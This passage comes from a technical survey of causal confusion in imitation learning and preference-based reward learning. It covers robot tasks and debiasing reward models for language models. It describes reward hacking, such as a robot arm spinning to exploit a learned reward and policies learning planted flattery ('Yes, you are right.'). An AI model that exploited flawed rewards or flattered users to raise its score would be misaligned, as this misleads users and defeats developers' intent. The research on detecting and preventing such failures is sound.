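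Now suppose the camera is wrong 20% of the time. When the camera and the light disagree in the demonstrations, the light is right 83% of the time, so the best predictor ignores the camera and copies the light. When the policy is deployed, the light shows the policy's last action, so the policy repeats its first action forever and is right half the time. A policy that used only the camera would be right 80% of the time.

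The demonstrations already contain every combination of camera image and light, so adding more or reweighting them would not correct this. Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026) point out in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* that methods for handling distribution shift change which states matter most in training but assume that the relation between observations and the right action stays the same. Here that relation changes, because the light no longer reflects what the expert saw. Masking the light would help, as would asking the expert about states that the policy reaches, because the expert's answers would show that the light was no longer informative.

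*On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats hidden causes as a separate problem from the one de Haan and colleagues studied. In its simulated recommendation task, with 100 expert demonstrations, imitation reached an optimal score when the distribution of the hidden context stayed the same, and did worse the more it shifted. The objection by Spencer and colleagues therefore applies well to the original experiments, where the added input was redundant, but less well to real driving, where people hear horns and notice things a camera misses.

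### Causes of future rewards

If developers have a reward, they can ask which inputs matter for earning it instead of which inputs the expert used. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) applies ICP to this problem. A Markov decision process (MDP) describes a task by its states, actions and reward, and by how actions change states. In a block MDP, several environments share all of these, but the policy sees the hidden state through observations that differ between environments. For example, a dish-washing robot may have to work in kitchens with different wallpaper.

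A policy needs more than the direct causes of the reward, because it is trained to maximise its return, the total reward over time. In CartPole, a task where a moving cart balances a pole, the reward at each moment depends only on the cart's position and the pole's angle, but their velocities determine the next position and angle. The policy therefore needs all the *causal ancestors* of the reward, meaning every variable with a path of arrows to the reward in the causal graph. Zhang and colleagues proved that these are sufficient under their assumptions. If two states have the same values for all the ancestors, then any given action earns the same immediate reward in both and leads to the same distribution over the ancestors' next values.

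To find the reward's ancestors, the procedure first runs ICP with the reward as the target. It then runs ICP on each variable it has found, looking for the variables that predict that variable's next value, and stops when it finds no new ones. In CartPole, the first run should return position and angle, and later runs should return the two velocities. With n variables, each run uses a significance level of α/n to limit the overall chance of a false discovery.

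The assumptions are strong. Every observation must reveal the hidden state exactly, variables may affect one another only from one step to the next, and each environment must result from an intervention on a single variable. The procedure also handles only linear relations and, like ICP, must search over all subsets of variables.

Zhang and colleagues tested the procedure on a system with three variables, one of which was a noisy copy of another's earlier value and had no effect on the others. Using data from three environments, the procedure dropped that variable. The procedure's predictions then stayed accurate when the researchers set the dropped variable to new values, while the error of a regression on all three variables could grow without limit.

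For images, they replaced ICP with a neural network that learns a representation useful for predicting rewards and later observations. The training also penalises the representation if another network can tell from it which environment the data came from. They evaluated this version in three ways, each with two training environments:

- On images of a running robot, it predicted the robot's movements against new background colours better than a model trained on the pooled data, and better than IRM.
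- When it imitated an expert on the same robot from new camera angles, its error rose, but more slowly than the error of ordinary methods.
- In a version of CartPole, they added inputs equal to the true state multiplied by 1 or 2 in training and by 3 in the test, and put noise on the true state to make the added inputs tempting. The drop in performance from training to test was much smaller than with ordinary reinforcement learning or IRM.

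These results are encouraging, but there is no proof that the neural version finds the ancestors. In each test, the nuisance also varied during training, so the method could learn that the nuisance was unstable. The ancestors are also defined relative to whatever reward the developers provide, so they include any unwanted causes of that reward.

### When invariance helps a policy

Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Policy Learning*, ask when a policy benefits from using only invariant inputs. In their setting, a policy sees some inputs, chooses one action and receives a reward, which may also depend on variables it can't see. The distribution of the inputs and hidden variables can change between environments, but how the reward responds to them can't. The goal is to maximize the average reward in the worst environment.

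They proved that if nothing relevant is hidden, ordinary learning on the pooled data with all the inputs already achieves this goal. The relation between inputs, actions and rewards is then the same in every environment, so there is no reason to drop an input. This agrees with Spencer and colleagues' argument and relies on similar idealisations, namely that data are plentiful and every environment covers the full range of inputs.

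Hidden variables change the result. In a simplified version of their example, the policy sees X but not U:

X = γU + noise

R = U + noise for action 0, and −U + noise for action 1

Suppose U and the noise terms are independent normal variables with variance 1. In training, γ = 1, so a positive X suggests a positive U. The best policy chooses action 0 whenever X is positive and earns an average reward of 0.56. In a new environment with γ = −1, the same policy averages −0.56. A policy that ignored X would average zero in both environments. X predicts the reward only as a stand-in for the hidden cause U, as formatting does when nobody records length.

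Finding the invariant inputs from old records takes an extra step, because the policy that produced those records may itself have used X, and its actions then carry information about X. Saengkyongam and colleagues correct for this by resampling the records with weights based on

new policy's probability of the action, given the selected inputs / old policy's probability of it, given all inputs

The resampled data look as if they came from a policy that uses only the selected inputs. An invariance test like ICP's can then accept or reject that set of inputs, and the procedure returns the best policy it finds that uses an accepted set.

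If the procedure identifies the invariant sets correctly, this policy does at least as well in every environment as always taking the same action. It is the best policy in the worst case only if there are also possible environments where the unstable inputs carry no information about the hidden variables. If those inputs still carry useful information in future environments, dropping them can reduce reward, just as it reduced accuracy in the comparisons of real datasets.

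Saengkyongam and colleagues applied the method to records of about 5,700 patients who took warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies from person to person. The policy used ten features to choose a low, medium or high dose. They divided the research centres into four groups, roughly by continent, then trained on three and tested on the fourth. The invariant policy did about as well as the policies that ignored the differences between groups. A search for causes of the reward at the 5% level identified no individual feature as a cause, but it indicated that at least one of race and a gene called VKORC1 was.

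To create a case where invariance should matter, they then hid the two genetic features and added an artificial input computed from them, using a multiplier that differed between groups. The invariant policy now beat the alternatives in most test groups, though in one it failed to exclude the artificial input. These results show that the method can work when a hidden cause and an unstable stand-in for it are both present, but the unaltered medical data gave no evidence of a benefit.

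### Randomising the starting state

The search over masks needs an expert to question or a reward to measure. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, avoid both by controlling how each demonstration begins. They choose the starting state at random, let the expert act, and then check each input as follows:

1. Test whether the input's first value depends on any variable in the starting state.
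2. Test whether that same state variable is associated with the expert's actions over the next few steps.
3. Mask the input if no state variable passes both tests.

There is no previous action at the first step, so an indicator of the previous action has a value then that is unrelated to a randomly chosen state. The tests would be much less useful later in an episode, when almost everything is correlated because of a shared history.

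Pfrommer and colleagues tried this on images from CartPole and from Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm moves to a target. They added a marker that showed the previous action, a coloured square in CartPole and a moving dot in Reacher. An autoencoder reduced the images to 3 numbers for CartPole and 12 for Reacher. In CartPole, the method masked exactly the number that represented the square. In both tasks, the resulting policies did substantially better than plain imitation and came close to policies trained with the marker covered by hand. A gap remained in Reacher, probably because the autoencoder had not fully separated the dot from the rest of the scene.

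The method assumes, among other things, that the expert uses only information derived from the state. Under these assumptions, and with enough demonstrations, it will not mask an input that the expert uses, but it may keep inputs that the expert ignores. For example, a car's shadow and its steering both depend on the car's position, so the method would keep the shadow. It also requires measurements of the starting state, which are easy to get in a simulator but may not be available for a real scene.

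### Masks for a robot's image features

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, applied the search over masks to a larger network. Two simulated robot arms had to pick up a red cube and pass it from one to the other. Six irrelevant cubes, always in the same places, appeared in the training scenes but not in the test scenes. Each image became a 512 × 15 × 20 array of 153,600 features, and the search used episode rewards to choose a mask for them. The table gives the transfer success rate in the test scenes, averaged over three training runs with 50 episodes each.

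| Training method | Successful transfers |
|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 23% |
| Mask chosen by the search | 82% |
| Random mask | 48% |
| No features masked | 2% |
| Plain imitation, always six extra cubes, with varied positions and colours | 34% |
| Plain imitation, one to six extra cubes, with varied positions and colours | 91% |

In the original scenes, plain imitation succeeded 89% of the time and imitation with the selected mask 96%, so most of the difference appeared after the irrelevant cubes were removed.

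The search clearly helped, but the result is weak evidence that it found the causes of the expert's actions. Even a random mask more than doubled the success rate of plain imitation, presumably because training with random masks discourages reliance on any one feature. Using all the features in the same network worked very badly, perhaps because it was hardly ever trained with all of them present. Estimating a separate weight for each of 153,600 features would take at least that many episodes. And relying on the extra cubes can lower returns only if some of the episodes change or remove them.

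Chen and colleagues argue that this approach can work even if features don't represent separate things. Their proof shows that the rule linking the expert's action to its causes is well defined even when the inputs influence one another. But if a single feature responds to both the red cube and the other cubes, a mask can't keep the information about one and discard the rest.

The last row of the table supports Spencer and colleagues. Training on varied demonstrations worked better than the mask, without any attempt to identify causes. It worked so well because some of the training scenes were close to the test scenes. It also required new demonstrations, which can be expensive to collect on a real robot.

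### Long tasks with a known graph

Tagor and colleagues studied cases where more coverage is not enough because the expert has information the learner lacks. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot with eight controllable joints walks through a maze in the wind. The expert observes which way the robot is facing, while the learner has only a compass that the wind disturbs. The compass reading is associated with the expert's turns in the demonstrations, but this association changes when the wind does. A second task uses a humanoid robot with 21 controllable joints, with ground tremors in place of wind and a vibration sensor in place of the compass.

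Tagor and colleagues gave the learner a causal graph and used the sequential π-backdoor criterion to choose which inputs the learner should condition on. Applying the criterion exactly would be impractical for episodes of 1,000 or 2,000 steps, because the selected inputs accumulate over time. They assumed that influences last at most k steps and that the causal structure stays the same, so they could solve a short problem once and reuse the answer. A window of 1 to 10 steps worked well, while most methods did worse with no history or with 100 steps.

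They trained each imitation method once with all the inputs and once with only those selected from the graph, then changed the wind or the tremors. Besides direct imitation, they used SQIL and IQ-Learn, which also practise in the environment and learn how actions affect later results. Each pair below gives the success rate with all inputs, then with the selected inputs.

| Task | Expert | Direct imitation | SQIL | IQ-Learn |
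|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, medium maze | 87.6% | 0% / 77.9% | 0% / 90.7% | 0% / 84.3% |
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 55.9% | 0% / 39.8% | 0% / 45.0% | 0% / 58.9% |
| Humanoid, medium maze | 33.8% | 5.4% / 10.4% | 0.1% / 24.7% | 2.4% / 19.1% |
| Humanoid, large maze | 7.0% | 5.0% / 8.0% | 0% / 8.0% | 0% / 3.0% |

In the last row, where even the expert seldom succeeded, the gain for direct imitation is smaller than its statistical error, while SQIL's gain is about three times its error. In the other rows, excluding the misleading sensor made a large difference, but the choice of learning method also mattered. Direct imitation with the right inputs fell further behind the expert in longer tasks because small errors accumulated, the problem Spencer and colleagues emphasise. GAIL with the right inputs succeeded 74.1% of the time in the first task, 7.3% in the second and never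 in the humanoid mazes.

When the wind and tremors had the same distribution as in the demonstrations, the policies with all the inputs performed about as well as the others, and sometimes better. A developer who tested only under those conditions might well have chosen the policies that later failed.

These experiments are strong evidence that the right inputs matter, but they don't show that a learner can discover them. The researchers supplied the causal graph themselves, because they had built the environments and knew that the compass and the vibration sensor influenced nothing else. On a real robot, someone would have to know this about each sensor before the method could exclude it.

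## Experiments on rewards learned from preferences in robot tasks

The policies in the previous section learned by copying an expert. A policy trained on a learned reward can go further wrong, because training pushes it towards any behaviour that the reward model overvalues. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using simulated robots whose true reward is a formula with known inputs.

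The experiments used three main tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In the other two, a robot arm feeds a person with a spoon or scratches an itch on a person's arm. To get recordings of varied quality, the researchers ran an expert policy and replaced anything from none to all of its actions with random ones. In each of the 52,326 possible pairs of 324 recordings, they labelled the one with the higher true reward as preferred. They trained a reward model on these labels, then used reinforcement learning to train a policy on the model's scores.

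| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success, policy trained on learned reward | Success, policy trained on true reward | Learned reward's average score for the two policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 45.0, 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% | 277.2, 124.0 |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% | 16.6, 10.3 |

In every task, the learned reward gave the bad policy a higher score than the good one, as the last column shows. The fault was therefore in the reward, not in a failure of reinforcement learning to find good behaviour.

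In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun. Joint speed was weakly correlated with high reward in the recordings, so the reward model gave it a small positive weight. Spinning raised joint speed so much that, even with this small weight, it outweighed everything else in the predicted reward, much as one large fake badge did in the rating example.

More data raised success in the feeding task from 5.7% with 780 pairs to 43.7% with 7,140 and 60.3% with 52,326, but made little difference to success in the other two tasks. The exception among the tasks tried was HalfCheetah, a running robot whose learned reward roughly agreed with the true one with the two larger datasets. Its true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed.

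### The right input and the wrong function

The feeding robot made a different kind of mistake. Let d be the spoon's position relative to the mouth along a line through the head, negative in front of the face and positive behind it. Along this line, the true reward for distance is −|d|. In most of the recordings the spoon approached from the front, where −|d| equals d, and the reward model learned something close to d.

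With the spoon 20 cm in front of the mouth, the true and learned rewards are both −20, and at the mouth both are 0. At 20 cm behind the mouth, the true reward is −20 again, but the learned reward is +20. The policy therefore learned to move the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

The reward model was right to use d, because d is a direct cause of the reward. A Markov blanket search would be correct to return d, and an invariance test would also accept it. If the spoon came from the front in every environment, the wrong formula would also be the same in all of them. Deleting d would remove information needed to compute the reward. Selecting among these inputs cannot fix the error, because selection determines which variables a function takes, not how the function uses them.

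Recordings with the spoon behind the head would help, if there were enough of them. A designer could also replace d with |d|. If both were candidates, data from the front alone could not distinguish them, just as data in which formatting and length were always equal could not distinguish those two, so the designer would have to choose |d| based on knowledge of the feeding task. A better-fitted function of the original inputs can also work. Larger reward networks steadily improved the feeding policy when trained on the largest dataset, and in one later experiment, apparently with a larger network and the same inputs, the policy succeeded 97.3% of the time.

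Itch scratching needs a more complicated reward function. The tool must touch the target, at a point far enough from its last contact, without pressing too hard. The reward model's inputs included everything needed to compute this, but it failed to learn the rule even with more data, a larger network and no irrelevant inputs. When Tien and colleagues added one input that recorded whether the robot had just scratched successfully, performance improved drastically. They suspect that the network learns simple correlations that hold throughout a recording more readily than a rule in which each input matters only in certain circumstances.

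### Distractors, noise and hidden causes

Selecting inputs did help in Reacher. The true reward there depends on five of the 13 inputs, which give the tip's position relative to the target and the forces at the joints. The other eight, such as joint angles and speeds, are distractors. The policy got worse almost in proportion to the number of distractors left in, and removing them all improved it greatly. In feeding, removing the distractors did not help, because the main error involved d. In both tasks, Tien and colleagues knew what to remove because they had the formula for the true reward, which developers who rely on human raters do not have.

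They also made the simulated rater less reliable, in four ways:

- The rater chose with Bradley–Terry probabilities instead of always picking the better recording, which put errors in under 3% of the labels.
- The rater gave less weight to the early part of each recording.
- The rater skipped pairs in which both recordings were bad.
- The rater gave the wrong answer 10% of the time.

The policies did far worse, yet test accuracy stayed high, and in the first and third cases it was at least as high as with perfect labels. In feeding, this may be because the first kind of noise made the learned reward less accurate only on the states that policies reached. On those states, its distance from the true reward was 0.164, against 0.130 for the reward learned without noise. On the training recordings, it was closer to the true reward than the reward learned without noise (0.136 against 0.165).

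Hiding causal features from the learned reward reduced success the most. In the feeding task, success fell from 97.3% to 4.0% when the reward could not depend on the food's position, as the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without seeing the food's position, so a reward can need inputs that the policy trained on it does not.

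Two natural remedies failed. Penalising the policy for moving away from the training recordings made matters worse, because the policy found ways to exploit the penalty too. The second remedy, tried in a preliminary test, was to collect new comparisons of the policy's own behaviour over 50 rounds and keep training the reward model on them. Test error stayed very low, but performance stayed poor. New ratings of a policy's behaviour may therefore expose a reward model's reliance on a wrong input without correcting it, even when the model is trained on those ratings.

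### Selecting inputs from behaviour and preferences alone

Some methods are designed to remove distractors that no one has identified in advance. In *Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity*, Muslimani, Grooten and colleagues (2024) start by removing 80% of the connections from the inputs to the reward network. After every 100 updates, their method drops the weakest fifth of the remaining connections and adds the same number of new ones where the gradient of the loss is largest. It improved on several existing methods in simulated control tasks with many added inputs.

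In the main experiments, though, the added inputs were independent random numbers unrelated to the preferences. With enough data, it becomes clear that such inputs are useless. Joint speed in Reacher is harder to remove because it helps predict the label. Similarly, a method that keeps strong connections would keep the badge in the rating example.

Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024) apply invariance instead in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*. They infer a reward from several experts' demonstrations, treat each expert as an environment, and add the IRMv1 penalty. They assume all experts pursue the same goal and differ only in their habits. In a grid where three groups of experts took different routes to one goal, the reward learned without the penalty overfitted the demonstrations, while the reward learned with it reflected all the routes.

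Ovinnikov and colleagues then learned rewards for five simulated walking and running robots, changed physical properties such as body mass, and trained new policies on the learned rewards. Over a wide range of changes to body mass, the penalty improved the results for three robots and did not harm the other two. These results are somewhat optimistic because they are reported for the best penalty strengths for each robot. The variety among the demonstrations also came from random noise in the actions, which makes this a mild test of a method meant for experts with different preferences. As with groups of raters, the penalty cannot remove a habit that all the experts share.

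### Choosing which preferences to collect

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, study the case where developers have a fixed set of recordings and can only choose which ones to compare. They built six small grid tasks in which the misleading cue is an extra observation, a position or a colour. In one task, the agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. Good recordings end with the agent standing still at the goal, so a reward model may learn to reward still water. In another task, the agent must fetch a key, and most of the keys in the training data are yellow.

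Their remedy, IMPEC, uses a reward network that keeps a probability distribution over its weights, and so has a measure of its own uncertainty. The method repeats three steps:

1. Find the recording whose rank, once known, would reduce the uncertainty about the weights most.
2. Ask the rater to compare it with recordings already ranked, until its place in the ranking is clear.
3. Add every preference that the ranking implies to the training data.

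A ranking of 30 recordings with no ties implies 435 preferences. Adding another recording to the ranking takes only about five comparisons, even without help from the network.

With 300 comparisons, IMPEC's policies averaged 17.7 in a task with lava to avoid, compared with 8.7 for ordinary preference learning. IMPEC's average was higher in all six tasks, but with five runs per task the evidence is modest. The p-value was 0.01 in the task where the goal's position was the misleading cue and between 0.08 and 0.10 in three others. The remaining two showed no clear difference. The averages depend mostly on how often a run fails completely. In a larger test, IMPEC failed in 2 of 25 runs and ordinary learning in 6. Ordinary learning needed 1,500 comparisons to become as consistent as IMPEC.

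IMPEC can succeed only if some recordings separate the cue from the goal, for example because the agent stopped somewhere else and the water settled there. The method makes the rater more likely to see these recordings and gets more labels from each one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it may be sensitive to noisy preferences. A single wrong answer can misplace a recording in the ranking and so produce many wrong labels.

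### Asking people for their reasons

A rater who explains a choice gives more information than the choice alone. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses such explanations in a task where people choose between mushrooms described by six features. If someone says that colour and shape decided the choice, the method treats the other four features as irrelevant. It then creates new pairs by swapping one or more of those four features between the mushrooms, and keeps the original label. If the mushrooms differ in all four, one answer yields 15 extra comparisons. Raters can also say which mushroom is better on each feature, and the loss is a weighted sum of the errors on whole-mushroom and single-feature comparisons.

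In the rating example, suppose a rater prefers a long correct answer to a short incorrect one and gives correctness as the reason. The method would add a comparison that the rater never made, in which a short correct answer beats a long incorrect one. A rater who likes length might have judged that pair the other way, in which case the added label would match the intended reward but not the rater's behaviour.

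This method learned accurate rewards from fewer comparisons, especially when few features mattered, both with simulated answers and with answers from a study of 36 people. But Peng and colleagues gave the participants a reward formula and trained them to apply it, so they could look up the right reasons. People rating answers have no such formula, and the study of PRISM described earlier found that raters' accounts of what influenced them were barely related to the effect of length on their ratings.

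Peng and colleagues' method also needs a list of features. ReCouPLe, which Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, works with reasons written as ordinary sentences. A frozen language model turns the description of the task into a list of numbers θ and the reason into another, ψ. A trainable network turns each recording into a list φ of the same length, and the reward is the inner product φ·θ. ReCouPLe splits φ into a part that lies along the reason and a remainder:

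φ₁ = (φ·ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ

φ₂ = φ − φ₁

The reward splits in the same way, into r₁ = φ₁·θ and r₂ = φ₂·θ. For a pair in which the rater preferred recording a to recording b, the stricter version of the loss is

−log P(a preferred to b, using r₁ only) + λ (r₂(a) − r₂(b))² + μ max(0, |r₁| / (|r₁| + |r₂|) − α)

The first term makes the stated reason account for the choice. The second stops the rest of the reward, r₂, from distinguishing the two recordings, and the third keeps r₁ from making up the whole reward. A looser version replaces the second term with one that only encourages r₁ to differ more than r₂ between the two recordings. Once trained, the model scores new behaviour with the whole reward, without further reasons.

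To test it, Hwang and colleagues simulated a robot arm that must handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red in some tasks and always blue in others, and the test swapped the colours. Every preference came with the reason that the cube was larger. The table gives the reward model's accuracy with swapped colours when the task was to pick up the larger cube. Guessing would give 50%.

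| Training method | Two tasks, cube properties as inputs | Two tasks, images as inputs | Four tasks, images as inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| This task alone, no reasons | 54.0% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| All tasks together, no reasons | 60.0% | 16.7% | 53.3% |
| Reasons in a simple extra loss term | 62.0% | 29.0% | 80.7% |
| ReCouPLe, stricter version | 82.0% | 70.7% | 96.0% |

With the original colours, every method was at least 83% accurate on this task. The second row shows some benefit from the idea behind invariance methods, since the misleading colour differs between tasks, but giving reasons helped much more. However, when the inputs were cube properties and training used four tasks, ReCouPLe did slightly worse at pulling the larger cube than joint training without reasons (86.0% against 90.7%).

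When only a quarter of the pairs had reasons, accuracy was still 78.3% in the first column's setting. Removing the second term of the loss lowered average accuracy on swapped colours from 87.2% to 72.6%. In a separate set of tasks with more varied reasons, accuracy on a task absent from training was 66.3% with reasons and 54.7% without.

### When the stated reasons are wrong

Hwang and colleagues generated all these reasons from the true reward, so every reason was correct. They note that real reasons may be noisy or costly to collect. Their closest test to noisy reasons replaced the single sentence with 16 paraphrases, which were all still true, though some mentioned colour, such as "red cube is larger". Accuracy rose from 82.0% to 86.7%.

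The form of the loss suggests that false reasons could do harm in two ways. In the cube data, the preferred cube in a given task always has the same colour, so nothing contradicts a rater who says "because it is red". The network could satisfy the loss by associating that reason with colour, and would then probably fail when the colours were swapped. A false reason can also contradict the data. If a rater picks a long incorrect answer over a short correct one and says it was more accurate, the first term of the loss pushes the model towards rating the incorrect answer as more accurate.

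### Masks from a language model

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), from a separate team, uses a language model to determine which inputs matter. Its data are demonstrations paired with instructions. For example, a demonstration of a robot arm carrying a mug around a laptop is paired with "Stay away from the laptop". Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from demonstrations. This version assumes that a person chooses a path with probability proportional to exp(total reward).

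The robot's state has 19 numbers, including the positions of the gripper, the person, the laptop and the table. The language model GPT-4o reads the instruction and sets a mask value m(j) to 1 if number j is relevant and 0 if it isn't. Training then minimises

IRL loss + λ Σ (1 − m(j)) |r(s with noise added to number j) − r(s)|

where the sum runs over all 19 numbers and over the states s in the demonstrations. The reward also takes the instruction as an input. The second term penalises the model when noise in a supposedly irrelevant number changes the reward. De Haan and colleagues' search needed an expert or a measured reward to choose a mask, whereas here the language model supplies it from the instruction.

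In simulation, the preferences covered five features, each of which the person could seek, avoid or ignore. A model trained on language and demonstrations without masks needed, on average, 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match the model with masks. Hwang and colleagues also collected 1,200 demonstrations on a real robot arm and used each learned reward to choose among recorded paths. They measured how far the chosen path fell short of the best one under the true preference. This shortfall was 59.4% smaller with correct masks than without masks, and 44.8% smaller with masks from the language model.

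The experiments did include wrong masks. Setting masked inputs to zero worked well with correct masks but poorly with the language model's masks, especially with more demonstrations, probably because a wrong mask permanently removes an input that the reward needs. The penalty was much more robust, since the model can still learn from the demonstrations to use an input that the mask wrongly excludes.

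The masks were more accurate when the instruction was clear. In a test with six simple preferences, clear instructions led to masks that included every relevant number, and 79% of the numbers they marked were relevant. With vague instructions such as "Stay away", only 53% of the marked numbers were relevant, and the masks missed 9% of the relevant ones. Another language model, GPT-5, then compared each demonstration with the shortest path to work out what the person was avoiding. It recovered the right instruction 76.4% of the time, which raised the share of marked numbers that were relevant from 53% to 71%, but also raised the share of relevant numbers missed from 9% to 12%.

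A strong penalty on an input has nearly the same effect as deleting it before fitting. This is harmless if the input never influenced the demonstrator, as in these simulations. If it did, the fitted model attributes some of its effect to correlated inputs, as in the earlier example that left out length.

### What reasons and masks add to preferences

In the cube data for a single task, size and colour always go together, so the preferences alone cannot show which one mattered. To find out, developers could show the rater a large blue cube and a small red one, or ask the rater for a reason.

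The new comparison is better evidence of what the rater responds to. But only a reason or a mask can exclude an unwanted cause such as length, and only if the person who writes it has the intended reward in mind. That person doesn't have to be the rater. In the cube experiment, the researchers attached one sentence to every preference, so the designers in effect stated the intended cause. Like the causal graphs that Tagor and colleagues supplied, these reasons and instructions test whether a method can use correct knowledge, but don't show where that knowledge would come from.

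The sources also differ in how much information they give about the function. In the feeding task, a mask could mark the spoon's position relative to the mouth as relevant, but a reward that kept rising as the spoon moved past the mouth and behind the head would still satisfy the mask. Anyone who understands the reason "the spoon came closer to the mouth" can rule out that reward, but ReCouPLe would have to learn from the recordings how "closer" relates to the spoon's position. If the spoon always came from the front, d would fit the reason as well as −|d|.

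## Causal methods in reward models for language models

The robots' reward models took in positions, speeds or pictures of a few cubes. A reward model for language takes in a prompt and an answer as text, which is not already divided into the meaningful variables that a Markov blanket search or ICP needs.

### From text to variables

Word count is easy to measure, but measuring flattery requires a definition and a person or model to apply it. Their mistakes leave part of the flattery unmeasured. If random measurement error has the same variance as flattery itself, holding the measurement constant still leaves half of the variance in flattery. Features that accompany flattery, such as exclamation marks, then still help predict the rating, so a selection method will keep them.

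The alternative is to let a network learn the variables. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, point out that without further assumptions nobody can recover the hidden variables behind text or images from the data, even when those variables are independent. For a simple case, suppose that correctness C and length L are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and define

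U = (C + L) / √2

V = (C − L) / √2

U and V are also independent and normal with variance 1, and they carry the same information as C and L. A network could learn either pair and describe the texts equally well. If it learned U and V, the intended reward would depend on both, since C = (U + V) / √2. Dropping either would discard part of correctness and keep part of length.

Recent methods therefore change how the reward model learns, so that its score depends on some properties of the text and not on others. These methods still need a way to determine which properties the score should depend on. Of the five methods tested below, two rely on their designers for this, one on a language model, one on the preference labels and one on the prompt.

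### Penalising an attribute that designers name

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, ask the designers to name an unwanted attribute Z, such as length. The aim is *counterfactual invariance*:

r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for all values z and z′

Here T(z) is the prompt and answer as they would have been if Z had taken the value z. When Z is length, this condition means that an answer would have received the same score if its author had written it at half the length.

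Training for this directly would require the same answer at several lengths, and Wang and colleagues consider such texts very hard to produce. They use a consequence of invariance instead. In their causal graph, a score that is counterfactually invariant to length is also statistically independent of length. They sort the answers into bins by length and minimise

−log P(chosen preferred to rejected) + λ Σ MMD(scores in bin m, scores in bin m′)

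where the sum runs over pairs of bins and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two distributions are. It looks for the function, within a chosen family, whose average differs most between them.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that independence is only a necessary condition for invariance. Suppose a reward model gives short answers a score of C, their correctness, and long answers a score of −C. If correctness varies symmetrically around zero, both groups have the same distribution of scores and the penalty is zero. Yet lengthening a correct short answer until it counts as long would turn its high score into a low one. Only the preference loss would discourage this particular function.

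Independence is not even necessary for counterfactual invariance if length and correctness are associated in the data for some other reason. If making an answer longer doesn't change its correctness, a reward for correctness alone is counterfactually invariant to length. But if longer answers in the dataset happen to be more correct, that reward is still associated with length, and the penalty pushes the model away from it.

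Wang and colleagues also test a *conditional* version, which applies the penalty separately to chosen and rejected answers. The table shows how each version would affect a linear score in the rating example, where raters respond to C + 0.5L, if the penalty were strong enough to remove all association with length. For the conditional version, the table groups answers by rating instead of by whether they were chosen or rejected.

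| Covariance of C and L | Intended reward | Score with no association with length overall | Score with no association with length at a given rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | C | C + 0.25L |
| 0.4 | C | C − 0.4L | C + 0.01L |

When correctness and length are unrelated, the unconditional penalty gives the intended reward, but the conditional one leaves half of the raters' weight on length. Among answers with the same rating, longer ones tend to be less correct because their length earned part of the rating. A reward for correctness alone would therefore seem biased against length, and the conditional penalty compensates by keeping some weight on length. When longer answers tend to be more correct, the unconditional penalty overcorrects and makes the score fall with length. To choose between the penalties, designers need to know both which attribute is unwanted and how it relates to the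 wanted ones.

### Results for causal rewards

Wang and colleagues trained reward models and policies from Llama-3 8B, an open language model, and measured the policies after reinforcement learning. To create a bias towards flattery, they put "Yes, you are right." in front of 80% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected ones. They drew 50 answers to each test prompt. The policy trained with an ordinary reward model used the phrase in all 50 answers for 92.7% of prompts. The unconditional penalty reduced this to 62.6% and the conditional penalty to 19.8%.

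The conditional version has an advantage here because the researchers added the phrase according to which answer was chosen, which makes it an effect of the label, like the badge in the rating example. Among chosen answers the phrase is random, so a reward for quality passes the conditional test. This result may not carry over to real flattery, which influences the rater. The user's tentative answer in the prompts is also correct, which makes the phrase true. The experiment therefore shows that a policy can unlearn a planted phrase, but it provides little evidence about agreement with users who are mistaken.

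Another test used training reviews filtered so that every positive one mentioned a particular concept, such as food in restaurant reviews. On film reviews, the conditional version cut the measured bias by about two thirds, but the policy's accuracy at classifying reviews fell from about 74% to 59%. The unconditional version cut the bias by about a third and raised accuracy to 88%. On restaurant reviews, both versions greatly improved accuracy.

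The remaining tests used biases that the researchers had not planted. When the named attribute was length, both versions won more comparisons against the starting model than an ordinary reward model with a length penalty did. When the attribute was demographic group, the average measured effect of gender, race and age on the policy's decisions was 0.058 for the unconditional version and 0.121 for ordinary training. General quality changed little.

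### When a theorem guarantees the separation

Ng and colleagues prove that a network can isolate the wanted variables under certain conditions. They define these variables as the largest set of hidden variables that is independent of S, a recorded stand-in for the unwanted attribute. If S changes the distribution of the unwanted variables enough, the data determine the wanted ones up to an invertible transformation. This means the learned representation contains the same information as the wanted variables but may mix them together, as U and V were mixed.

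This guarantee is stronger than the one a penalty on scores provides, but it depends heavily on how the theorem defines unwanted variables. If correctness is associated with length in the data, correctness counts as an unwanted variable.

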